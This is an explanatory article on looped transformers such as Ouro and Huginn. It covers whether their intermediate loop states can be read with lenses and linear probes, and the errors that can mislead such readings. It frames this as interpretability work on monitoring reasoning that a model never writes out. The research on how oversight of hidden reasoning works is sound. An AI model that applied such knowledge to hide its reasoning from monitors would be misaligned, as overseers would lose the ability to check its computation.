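# Whether the intermediate iterations of looped transformers can be decoded

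## What looped transformers are and what could be read from their loops

A looped transformer is a language model that applies one block of layers, with the same weights, several times before it produces each word. An ordinary transformer applies each layer once. Looping adds computation without adding stored weights, and each pass produces an intermediate result, which is a long list of numbers. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can turn those numbers into something people can understand, and about what they would find if they did.

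### From a prompt to a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token in the prompt. This vector is the token's hidden state, and the layers revise it one after another. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final token's hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

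Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, write an ordinary transformer as a chain of functions, which in words comes to

output = unembed( M( embed(prompt) ) )

where M stands for the whole stack of layers. A model that loops the stack three times is then

output = unembed( M( M( M( embed(prompt) ) ) ) )

and with a single loop the formula falls back to the ordinary case. The hidden state after the last shared layer of a loop is the loop end, which the next loop takes as its input. Unrolled depth is the number of layer applications in one forward pass, counting repeats. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay for general readers, has a small example: a four-layer network that runs layers 2 and 3 three times follows the path 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, and so has an unrolled depth of eight.

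*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) started this line of work with a network that ran one shared block repeatedly and could stop sooner on some tokens than on others.

### Carry loops and re-read loops

Looped models differ in how the prompt gets into the loop, and Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, sort them on that basis. In a carry loop the prompt enters once, as the starting state, and each pass works only on what the previous pass left:

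h(t+1) = f(h(t))

Here f is the looped block and h(t) is the set of hidden states, one per token, after t passes. In a re-read loop the block also receives an encoded copy of the prompt, e, which stays the same on every pass:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), e)

In a carry loop, h has to preserve anything from the prompt that the fourth pass needs through the first three. A re-read loop can recover a lost detail by reading the prompt again. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, defend re-reading by comparing it to gradient descent, which starts from an arbitrary guess and improves it in small steps, using the data at each step. If the data were used only at the start, the result would depend entirely on the starting point. Re-reading also helps a loop settle. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language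 Models*, found that untrained 12-layer networks without re-reading never settled stably at a fixed point, a hidden state that another loop leaves unchanged.

Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the state that enters the loop. Noise four times the size of that state made every carry model they tested produce broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times the size had little effect on the re-read models. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a carry loop starts from the prompt itself and the re-read models they tested start from random numbers anyway. It still shows that carry models depend on the loop state for the prompt, which re-read models can get from the input again.

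### Ouro and Huginn

Most knowledge of the internals of looped language models comes from two openly released models, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro is a carry loop, and Huginn is a re-read loop.

Zhu and colleagues, a team led from ByteDance, trained the Ouro family on 7.7 trillion tokens. The larger model, Ouro-2.6B, runs all 48 of its layers four times, for an unrolled depth of 192. The team started with eight loops but cut back to four after the training loss spiked. They then made the 48 layers by duplicating the 24 they already had.

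A language model learns by predicting the next token of real text, and the loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that came next. Training normally computes this loss once, at the top of the network. Zhu and colleagues computed it at the end of each of their model's four loops, using the same unembedding each time. This every-loop supervision directly pushes the state at the end of each loop towards a usable prediction.

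The four losses do not count equally. A small added component, the exit gate, takes each loop end and outputs the probability λ of stopping there, given that the model has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly loop t is therefore

p(t) = λ(t) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(t−1))

and the last loop takes whatever remains. If the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 on the first three loops, the four exit probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The quantity that training minimises for each token is

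p(1)ℓ(1) + p(2)ℓ(2) + p(3)ℓ(3) + p(4)ℓ(4) − βH(p)

where ℓ(t) is the prediction loss at loop t, and H(p) is the entropy of the exit probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. The constant β sets how much the entropy counts.

Without the entropy term, the early loops would probably lose their supervision. Later loops tend to predict better, so the gate shifts weight towards them. They then get more training and improve further, which shifts still more weight to them, until the last loop has all of it. The entropy term penalises this concentration of weight. In a second stage, the team froze the language model and trained only the gate to predict whether another loop would lower the loss enough to be worth running.

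Huginn-0125 came from a group led from Tübingen and the University of Maryland. It has only eight distinct layers: two in a prelude that runs once, four in a core that loops, and two in a coda that runs once at the end. Geiping and colleagues give the whole computation in four lines:

e = P(prompt)

s(0) = random noise

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

output = C(s(r))

P, R and C are the prelude, core and coda, and the coda includes the unembedding. For each training step, the team drew the number of loops, r, at random from a distribution with a mean of 32 and a long tail of much larger values. At 32 loops, the unrolled depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Researchers who study the model's hidden states often run 16 loops, for a depth of 68.

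Training applied the loss only to the final output, so nothing directly trained Huginn's intermediate loop ends to be readable in the way Ouro's are. However, because r varies, loop 25 is the last loop on some training steps, and its state then goes through the coda and counts towards the loss. Loop 3 is almost never last. Huginn's later loop ends were therefore sometimes trained as final states, always with the coda as their decoder, and its earliest ones hardly at all.

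| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.6 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Distinct layers | 48, all in the loop | 2 prelude, 4 core, 2 coda |
| Kind of loop | carry | re-read |
| Starting state | the embedded prompt | random noise |
| Loops in training | 4 (8 in the first phase) | random, mean 32 |
| Unrolled depth | 192 | 132 at 32 loops, 68 at 16 |
| Loss | at every loop end | on the final output only |
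| Stopping early | learned exit gate | no gate; can stop once successive predictions barely differ |
| Size of hidden state | 2,048 numbers | 5,280 numbers |

The two models differ in nearly everything, so when a result holds in Ouro and fails in Huginn, the cause could be the supervision, the re-reading, the size of the loop or the training data. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, treat the two as the leading examples of the main families of looped models, and separate some of these choices by training matched models from scratch. At 730 million weights, the Huginn-style design beat the Ouro-style one on all ten of their benchmarks, but the benchmarks measure performance and don't test how readable the models' states are. Huang and colleagues note that comparisons of internal mechanisms across the two families remain scarce.

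### Why the unwritten part matters

Today's strongest models work through hard problems in text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second model can read this text and look for signs of trouble. Reasoning inside a model's loops leaves no such text, and Olszowiec and colleagues observe that reasoning a model never writes down cannot be monitored this way.

There is decent evidence that loops perform useful computation that the model doesn't write out. Zhu and colleagues trained small models on nested arithmetic, with up to 24 operations in one expression, and required them to give only the answer, so any partial results stayed out of the output. On the longest expressions, a two-layer network was right 7.5 percent of the time, while a two-layer network that looped six times reached 78 percent. An ordinary twelve-layer network, which does the same amount of computation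 as the looped one, reached 34.8 percent. Huginn also depends on its loops. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Geiping and colleagues measured its accuracy at zero with one loop and about 35 percent with 32, although in these tests the model was free to write out its steps.

If loops carry out step-by-step reasoning in hidden states, they contain what researchers call a latent chain of thought. This possibility drew wide attention in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) referred to rumours about the model's architecture, while Astral Codex Ten described the model as looped. The Chinese company Z.ai built its flagship commercial model, GLM-5.4, to run a block of 28 layers twice, according to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, a Russian-language news report from kv.by.

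OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the worry about Astra by saying that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. As Astral Codex Ten reconstructs the argument, oversight depends on how much processing happens between one written token and the next, and 180 layers reached by looping hide no more than 180 separate layers would. That seems right about the amount of hidden computation, but it leaves out that loops might make this computation easier to read. An ordinary transformer's unembedding is never trained to work on the state after, say, layer 20. In a looped model, every pass ends at the same place in the network as the final pass, so the components that decode the final state have at least a chance of decoding the earlier ones.

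### Four things "decodable" can mean

People who call a loop's hidden state decodable could mean any of four things. To illustrate them, suppose the prompt is "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which Wang and Reid (2026) gave to both models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*.

Decoding an iteration could mean reading the next word from it. For example, a decoder applied at the end of loop 2 might rank "euro" highest. This is the least demanding sense of decoding, and the closest to what every-loop supervision trains for.

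They could mean an intermediate step, such as "Italy", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer but is the natural link between them. Recovering "Italy" from a hidden state would give some evidence of how the model got to "euro". The prediction alone does not, because the model might have stored a direct link between boots and euros. In a chain of thought, the steps should also come in order. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the 6 should appear before the 7 if the model works in steps.

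Decoding a loop could mean reading a property of the computation that need not correspond to any single word, such as whether the answer will be correct or whether the prompt is harmful. Investigators usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on hidden states with known labels. It is easy to measure the wrong property, because a loop's answer can match the model's final answer when both are wrong. Olszowiec and colleagues cite earlier work on Ouro and Huginn which found that matching the final answer and being correct are distinct properties of a loop.

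Or they could mean something the model itself can report about its own state, rather than something an outsider reads with an instrument. For example, an experimenter might add a vector for some concept to a hidden state and ask the model what it notices. An outsider's probe might recover the concept perfectly even if the model's own answer was a guess.

Reading something from a hidden state does not show that the model uses it. "Italy" could be present in the state without influencing the answer. Researchers can test for use with a causal intervention, in which they change the hidden state and check whether the output changes as predicted. If replacing "Italy" with "Japan" inside the loop changed the answer from "euro" to "yen", that would be good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

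Work on Ouro and Huginn has produced three views. The first is that the model's state at the end of each loop can be read as a prediction of the next word, as Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro's to be. The second is that the loops hold no readable chain of thought, mainly because Lu and colleagues found little sign of one when Huginn did arithmetic. The third is that the loops do hold readable intermediate steps. As a simple example, Wang and Reid recovered "Italy" from inside Ouro.

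## How lenses and probes read a hidden state

All three views are based on readings from a lens or a linear probe. A lens turns a hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, while a linear probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. Every such method assumes something about how the model stores information, and when that assumption fails, two methods can give opposite readings of the same state.

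### The logit lens

The simplest lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. As a formula, it is

logit lens(h) = unembed( norm(h) )

Here norm rescales the vector to a standard size, as the model does before its own unembedding. Softmax then turns the resulting scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

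This can work because a transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The final state is the intermediate state plus whatever the remaining layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero. The reading is sensible if the additions are small, or at least don't change what each number in the state represents. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the top guesses in the middle layers were often reasonable and moved gradually towards the final prediction. But nostalgebraist also noted that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still carry out the same computation. The unembedding would then produce nonsense, even though the hidden state still held all the information.

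A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "euro" with the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "yen" with (0, 1), and ignore the normalisation. To score a word, multiply its vector by the state entry by entry and add up the results. If the final state is (3, 1), "euro" scores 3 and "yen" scores 1, so the probability of "euro" is

e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88

Suppose an earlier layer stores the same content with the two numbers swapped, as (1, 3). The logit lens then assigns "yen", the wrong word, a probability of 88 percent. The state still contains all the information, since swapping the numbers back recovers "euro".

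### The tuned lens

Real models have this problem. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for the model GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In two other models, the top word in more than half of the layers was often just the token the model had read in. Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer:

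tuned lens(h) = unembed( norm( A h + b ) )

A is a matrix and b is a vector. Together they can rotate, stretch and shift the hidden state, which is enough to undo the swap in the toy example. Training adjusts only A and b to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible.

Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's output rather than the correct next word, so that training would not reward it for learning things the model hasn't. That seems right for studying predictions but awkward for finding intermediate steps. In the riddle about the currency of the boot-shaped country, if a state contains "Italy" and the model goes on to answer "euro", training pushes A and b towards mapping "Italy" to "euro". A tuned lens could then report "euro" at a layer where the model has only reached "Italy".

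The same team measured the transfer penalty, which is how much worse a lens does on a layer other than the one it was trained on. The penalty was low between nearby layers and rose as the statistics of the two layers' states became less similar. Researchers can also run this test between loops to find out whether two loops store content in the same form.

### The coda lens

Huginn comes with a decoder of its own, the coda. Lu and colleagues applied it, written here as C, to every hidden state in the loop:

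coda lens(s) = unembed( norm( C( norm(s) ) ) )

The coda lens assumes that a state resembles the ones the coda normally receives. This assumption is fair for a state at the end of a late loop but poor for one from the middle of a loop, which the coda never receives in normal use.

The coda is also much more powerful than a matrix, because its two transformer layers can use the states of earlier tokens and do further computation. If it produces the answer to a sum, the loop might have finished the sum, or the coda might have done the last step. Lu and colleagues found that the logit lens and the coda lens often give completely different readings of the same Huginn state.

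### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026. It relies on derivatives, which measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Nudge one number in an early hidden state, and each number in the final state moves a little. The table of all these responses is the Jacobian, and for a model with Ouro's hidden states it has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the lens uses an average, which Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, write in essentially this form:

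J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t), over many prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = unembed( norm( J h ) )

The condition t′ ≥ t means that effects on later words count as well as those on the next word. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the averaging separates a state's general tendency to produce a word from its effect in one context.

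According to *U-Space* (2026), the older logit lens in effect assumes that the remaining layers do nothing, while the Jacobian lens substitutes their average linear effect. In the toy example, if the later layers swap the two numbers, J is exactly the matrix that swaps them. J needs no training because it is computed from the model's derivatives.

How good is an average of derivatives as a summary of many complicated layers? Yan and colleagues proved that if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best straight-line fit from the earlier state to the later one:

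J = Cov(later, earlier) × Cov(earlier)⁻¹

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how much quantities vary together. Real hidden states aren't Gaussian and real layers aren't linear, so the fit has errors from both sources. In the model Qwen3-8B, both errors grew with the number of layers between the two states, which would explain why the Jacobian lens tends to fail in early layers. A small share of position pairs accounted for most of the effect. Building the lens from only the top 10 to 20 percent of positions made it considerably better at recovering intermediate concepts.

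A more basic limit is that the lens can't detect content without an average, first-order effect on the final states, because J contains only such effects. Suppose the toy state had a third number, which the later layers used to raise the score of "euro" on half of all prompts and lower it by the same amount on the other half. The effects would cancel in the average, so the third column of J would be zero and the lens would give the same words whatever the third number was. The lens also misses anything a model stores that doesn't influence the next word or the words after it. A linear probe might read such content easily.

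The definition assumes that each layer runs once. Wang and Reid extended it to loops by unrolling the model, treating every run of a layer as a separate layer. With loops and layers both numbered from zero, layer i in loop k of Ouro becomes layer 48k + i, and layer i in loop k of Huginn's core becomes layer 2 + 4k + i. Layer 10 in Ouro's third loop is therefore number 106 out of 192. Any state in the unrolled stack can then be the source and any later state the target, so the target need not be the final state. Wang and Reid fitted lenses to all four of Ouro's loop ends, using 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.

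### Linear probes

A linear probe gives each number in the hidden state a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ( w · h + b )

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b so that the output matches the known labels. When there are more than two possible labels, each label has its own weights, and softmax replaces σ.

Unlike a lens, a probe isn't limited to words, but the researcher must decide what to look for and find labelled examples. The form of the probe can also vary with the question. For comparing two candidate answers, Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used the score

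s(A, B) = w · ( h(A) − h(B) )

Swapping the candidates flips the sign, so this probe can't favour an answer because of where it appears.

A probe can also be nonlinear, and a nonlinear probe can find content that a linear one misses. In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer looped transformer to solve linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. They used a small two-layer neural network to recover the least-squares solution from each loop's state, and the recovery improved with every loop. But the more computation a probe can do, the harder it is to tell whether the model or the probe computed the result.

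### Readable bits

Accuracy is a crude measure of a reading, because it gives no credit for narrowing down the options. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, use a finer one. They trained small looped transformers on invented biographies, then measured how much of a fact, such as a person's birth city, was readable after each loop:

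M = log₂(K) − cross-entropy

K is the number of equally likely values. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the lens gives to the correct value. With 200 cities, log₂(K) is 7.64 bits, the information needed to identify one city. If the cross-entropy is 2.64 bits, then M is 7.64 − 2.64 = 5 bits. Five bits reduce the number of possibilities by a factor of 32, so the lens is about as informative as a list of six equally likely cities that includes the correct one.

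An M of zero means the lens does no better than guessing evenly among the values, and a lens that is confidently wrong scores below zero. In the toy example K is 2, so there is one bit to find. On the swapped state, the logit lens gives the right word a probability of 12 percent, which is a cross-entropy of 3.07 bits and an M of −2.07. After the learned swap, the right word gets 88 percent and M is 0.82. The state is identical in both cases, so readable bits measure the state and the reader together. Massoli and colleagues warn that a gap between two readers doesn't show how much information a state lacks.

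### How a probe can learn the task itself

Probes have many adjustable weights and often few examples to learn from. One of Kirin's tests had only 680 answers, each represented by 24,576 numbers taken from three layers in each of Ouro's four loops. A probe of that size could match its training labels even if the states contained nothing relevant, so Kirin compressed the numbers first and penalised large weights.

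Scoring the probe on new examples catches plain memorisation, but a probe can also pick up a rule that works on new examples and has little to do with the property in question. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher keeps the hidden states but swaps the real labels for random ones. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, every distinct word might get a random tag, so that "dog" is always a verb and "run" is always an adverb. The measure of interest is then

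selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 90 percent on real tags and 85 percent on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its accuracy could come from the probe's own learning rather than from the hidden state. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the property is absent, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it leaves open whether the probe relied on spurious features. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on parts of speech, which is one good reason to prefer linear probes.

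*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this check's assumption that random labels must be unrelated to what the states contain. It tested a probing method that scored 74 percent on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. That made the method the least selective in the comparison, although a different test had suggested the opposite. I think the objection has some force here, because a hidden state usually identifies its word, and anything that identifies the word makes that word's random tag easy to look up.

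Controls work best when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought would succeed when copied into another run. Early positions in the chain succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could have done well just by recognising the position. One control shuffled the real success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing gives 0.5. In a looped transformer, predictions tend to improve from loop to loop, so a probe that pools all the loops might only be telling late ones from early ones. Shuffling labels within each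 loop would expose this.

In Kirin's work on Ouro, a control with shuffled labels accounted for more than half of a probe's apparent lead over chance. The probe, at layer 8 in the first loop, picked the best of several candidate answers 40 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for guessing. A probe fitted to shuffled labels at the same place reached 35 percent, though this figure is rough because Kirin ran only one shuffled fit there.

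### Two errors in a study of Ouro

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether Ouro's hidden states reveal which of two replies to the same request a person preferred. In the first version of the paper, a small neural network called the evaluator picked the preferred reply 95.2 percent of the time, and a linear probe 84.5 percent. In the corrected version of November 2026, these figures are 64.7 and 61.5 percent.

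Position bias inflated the evaluator's score. The evaluator takes two replies and outputs a number, which is positive when it picks the first reply. Kirin had trained it on pairs in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. When Kirin reran that test, the evaluator scored 94.9 percent, but with the order reversed it scored 19.2 percent. In about three quarters of the pairs, it picked the first reply in both orders.

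Kirin separated the two influences by scoring each pair in both orders. With c for the chosen reply and r for the rejected one,

content part = ½ [ s(c, r) − s(r, c) ]

order part = ½ [ s(c, r) + s(r, c) ]

The order part averaged +1.26. If the content part for some pair is −0.5, the evaluator leans towards the wrong reply. But with the preferred reply first, the score is 1.26 − 0.5 = 0.76, and the original test would count the pair as correct because the score is positive. Counting only the content part gives the figure of 64.7 percent.

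The first version included a check on order, in which Kirin swapped 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. This shows that the evaluator responded to content, but a correlation can't detect a constant added to every score.

The linear probe's score came from leakage between training and test data. Kirin had made two rows from each pair, the difference between the replies' hidden states and the same difference with its sign reversed, and then split the rows at random. Many test rows were therefore training rows with the sign reversed. Reversing the sign of the probe's input also reverses the sign of its output, so a probe that had memorised one row would also get the other right. Splitting by pair removes the problem because it keeps both rows in the same set.

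Leakage can also push a score down. A second probe, which judged each reply separately, scored 21.75 percent, far below chance. For 74 percent of its test replies, the training data included the other reply from the same pair, which had the same conversation but the opposite label. The probe tended to repeat that opposite label. Kirin had taken the gap between the two probes as evidence that Ouro stores preference as a comparison between replies, but withdrew that evidence in the corrected version.

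### Surface cues

A probe may also succeed by reading something simpler that correlates with the property. If people preferred longer replies, for instance, a probe that only read length could appear to read preference. Kirin tested this for the preference data. A rule based on length and the size of the hidden states was right 52.9 percent of the time, so length alone doesn't explain the linear probe's modest 61.5 percent.

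Surface cues were a bigger problem when Kirin predicted whether Ouro's answers would be correct. On grade-school maths problems, the length of a solution and the model's confidence in its tokens gave an AUROC of 0.731, and the hidden states alone gave 0.745. Combining the two gave 0.797, so the hidden states added some information beyond the surface cues, but much less than their own score of 0.745 suggests.

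Kirin tested whether hidden states could forecast success on a set of logic puzzles, and stopped reading just before the line that announces the final answer. A later audit found that 56 percent of the responses had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking a finished answer, which is easier than forecasting one. Kirin's newer tests use only text in which the model hasn't yet given an answer.

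### Errors that loops make possible

Standard recording software attaches a recorder to each layer and saves its output. Ouro runs each layer once per loop, and each run overwrites the output saved from the previous one, so only the last loop's state survives. A researcher who didn't notice could mistake that state for the first loop's and conclude that Ouro reaches its answer in the first loop. Wang and Reid avoid this by giving each run its own recorder and checking that the saved states differ.

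Other faults produce no error message. Huginn starts from random noise, so two runs on the same prompt yield different states unless the researcher fixes the random seed. If the researcher sets the loop count in the ordinary way, the software doesn't track derivatives through the loops, so every Jacobian taken through them is zero.

Differences in how far states are from their lens targets can create a false trend. Jacobian lenses weaken with distance, and on Huginn they work only within about two loops of their target. Wang and Reid at first used four targets for Huginn's 16 loops, and states from later loops tended to be closer to the target of the lens that read them. They counted how often words related to a prompt about land animals appeared among each lens's top eight. The count rose steadily through the loops, as if the model were gradually accumulating the concepts. When they instead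 fitted a lens to the end of every loop, the total rose from 638 to 1,622, and related words appeared in all 32 layers that had previously shown none. The count no longer rose steadily but stayed roughly level across the middle loops. Comparisons between loops therefore need to use states at equal distances from their targets.

### Absence and use

When a lens or probe fails to read content, the content may still be there. The swapped state in the toy example is the simplest case, and Wang and Reid found a real one in Ouro. A lens aimed at the model's final state returned punctuation throughout the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop returned meaningful content from the second loop on. Ordinary mistakes can also hide content. In an intermediate version of the preference study, Kirin shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, the only part where the two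 replies differed. This made the inputs identical in 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, and the scoring counted every one as an error.

For this reason, Lu and colleagues say that their failure to find a chain of thought in Huginn doesn't rule one out. Failing to find something is stronger evidence that it is absent when the same method, on the same model and at the same distance, finds comparable content that is known to be there. Massoli and colleagues ran a version of the opposite check, which tests whether a method finds content that isn't there. They trained their lenses on some of the people whose biographies the model had memorised. The lenses worked on other people the model had memorised but scored below zero on people it had never encountered, so they were evidently reading facts from the model rather than supplying their own.

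Decoding a value from a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it. A linear probe is especially weak evidence of use, because it can decode a value that no later layer uses. A Jacobian lens is somewhat stronger evidence, because it is built from the model's own average responses to changes in the hidden state, but the average can be wrong for a particular prompt. With either method, testing whether the model uses the value requires a causal intervention.

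The Jacobian lens supplies a direction for each word, which researchers can use for this purpose. If u is the word's unembedding vector, the direction is

d = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged, and the division sets the length to 1. Adding a multiple of d to the hidden state injects the word, and subtracting (h · d)d removes it. For "euro" in the swapped toy state, d is (0, 1). Removing that direction turns (1, 3) into (1, 0), the later layers swap this to (0, 1), and the model now gives "yen" 73 percent. The answer changes as predicted, so the model was using what the lens read.

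Interventions also need controls, because almost any damage to a hidden state can change the answer. Wang and Reid also remove the direction of an unrelated word, which should not change the answer. Massoli and colleagues replace only the part of a state that a probe links to an entity, using the matching part from a different question, and check whether the answer changes to match the new entity. They compare this with replacing a random part of the same state. They also take replacements from questions that reach the same entity by another route, which should not change the answer.

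## The case that every loop ends in a readable prediction

The next word is the simplest thing to decode from a loop. On this view, the state at the end of each loop contains a prediction of that word, which later loops keep or replace. Ouro's training makes this almost true by design. It supervises the model's prediction after every loop, so applying the logit lens there repeats an operation from training. Zhu and colleagues even treat the text decoded at the end of a loop as a faithful account of what the model represents at that point.

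### Reading Ouro's loop ends

Wang and Reid tested Ouro-2.6B's intermediate predictions on passages from Wikipedia. They applied the unembedding to the state at the end of each loop and measured how far the resulting probabilities were from the final ones. The divergence was 1.7 nats after loop 1, 0.5 after loop 2 and 0.1 after loop 3. If the final output gave one word a probability of 100 percent, a divergence of 1.7 nats would mean that the intermediate prediction gave that word 18 percent, while 0.5 nats would correspond to 61 percent and 0.1 to 90 percent.

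The top word at the end of these loops matched the final top word for 60 to 92 percent of tokens, with the best match after loop 3. Loop 4 therefore changed the top word for only about 8 percent of tokens. When the model had to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was already the top word after loop 1. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of loop 2. That could be a partial result, but it is also the first word of the answer, "eighty-five".

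Readability drops sharply away from the loop ends. On eight chat prompts, Wang and Reid found that the top word matched the word that actually came next 64 to 71 percent of the time at Ouro's loop ends, but 1 to 7 percent of the time in the middle of a loop, where other lenses can find intermediate concepts. These figures aren't comparable with the 92 percent above, which used different text and a different target. Huginn's final state, after the coda, scored 63 percent on this measure, so Ouro's loop ends do about as well as a finished prediction.

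### Huginn's weaker readability

Huginn was not supervised at every loop, but its states are also somewhat readable. In the same test, the unembedding gave the right word at 15 to 25 percent of positions at nearly every depth of the loop. That is well below the rate at Ouro's loop ends, but above the rates in the middle of Ouro's loops and in the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer that never exceeded 9 percent there. Huginn's readings were also unconfident, giving the next word a probability of only 2 to 4.5 percent on average, compared with 61 to 65 percent at Ouro's loop ends.

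Wang and Reid's explanation is that training Huginn with a varying number of loops implicitly supervised those loops. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) likewise treats randomly varying the number of loops and supervising every loop as two ways to apply a next-word prediction loss to early loops.

Implicit supervision is a plausible but incomplete explanation. Huginn's unembedding was trained only on states that had passed through the coda, but Wang and Reid skipped the coda. Training also rarely stopped at the earliest loops, so implicit supervision should make late loops more readable than early ones, but readability is roughly level from the third loop on. In the explanation's favour, the probability of the next word peaks within each loop at the last layer, whose output the coda receives in normal use. Training a Huginn with a fixed number of loops would test the explanation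 fairly directly.

### When the next word settles

A draft could match the final word by luck, or match it in one loop and lose it in the next. Olszowiec and colleagues therefore measure when a prediction stops changing. If top(t) is the most likely word after loop t, and the model runs T loops, the decision iteration is

the smallest t for which top(t) = top(t+1) = … = top(T)

Suppose the top words over six loops are "lira", "euro", "lira", "euro", "euro", "euro". The decision iteration is 4, even though "euro" first appeared in loop 2.

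They applied this to eight models, using each model's own output layers. The models were Huginn, four versions of Ouro, LoopUS (a looped conversion of the ordinary model Qwen3-1.7B), and two more re-read loops, Parcae and Rec-OLMo. Each model first wrote answers to maths problems, arithmetic questions and a mix of harmful and harmless requests. The team then went back over the text and recorded every loop's prediction for every token. In six of the eight models, 76 to 89 percent of answer tokens settled in loop 1, averaged over the sets of prompts.

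| Model | Loops run | GSM8K answer tokens settled in loop 1 | 90% of these settled by | Prompt tokens settled in loop 1, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 85% | loop 2 | 66% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 82% | loop 2 | 63% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 90% | loop 2 | 65% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 89% | loop 2 | 66% |
| Parcae | 8 | 88% | loop 2 | 61% |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 87% | loop 2 | 77% |
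| LoopUS | 20 | 36% | loop 2 | 39% |
| Huginn | 16 | 29% | loop 9 | 53% |

LoopUS is only one loop behind the others, with 96 percent of its answer tokens settled by loop 2 on average. Huginn is the exception, since it settled a third of its answer tokens in loop 1 and needed 8 to 11 loops to reach 90 percent, depending on the prompts. Like Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo re-read the prompt and trained with a random number of loops, yet they settled early, so neither feature alone can explain Huginn's slowness. Their early settling also shows that a model can form good drafts in its first loop without Ouro's form of supervision.

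In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the top word of released Ouro-2.6B after one loop matched its top word after four loops at 94.9 percent of positions in GSM8K solutions. This is far above the 60 percent at the low end of Wang and Reid's range, but Jin and colleagues used solutions that the model had written itself, while Wang and Reid used Wikipedia. The difference in text helps to explain the gap, and the table's columns for answer and prompt tokens show a similar gap within a single experiment. A model that always writes its most likely word produces text that is easy for it to predict, and one loop is often enough for easy words.

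The probabilities keep changing after the top word settles. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73 to 88 percent of the total change came after that point, and the gap between the top two words kept growing. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, explain how large changes can leave the top word the same. Suppose three candidate words have scores of 5, 4 and 1. Adding 2 to every score keeps the order the same, and adding 2 to only the lowest score still leaves that word in last place. The top word changes only if another word gains on it by more than the gap between their scores.

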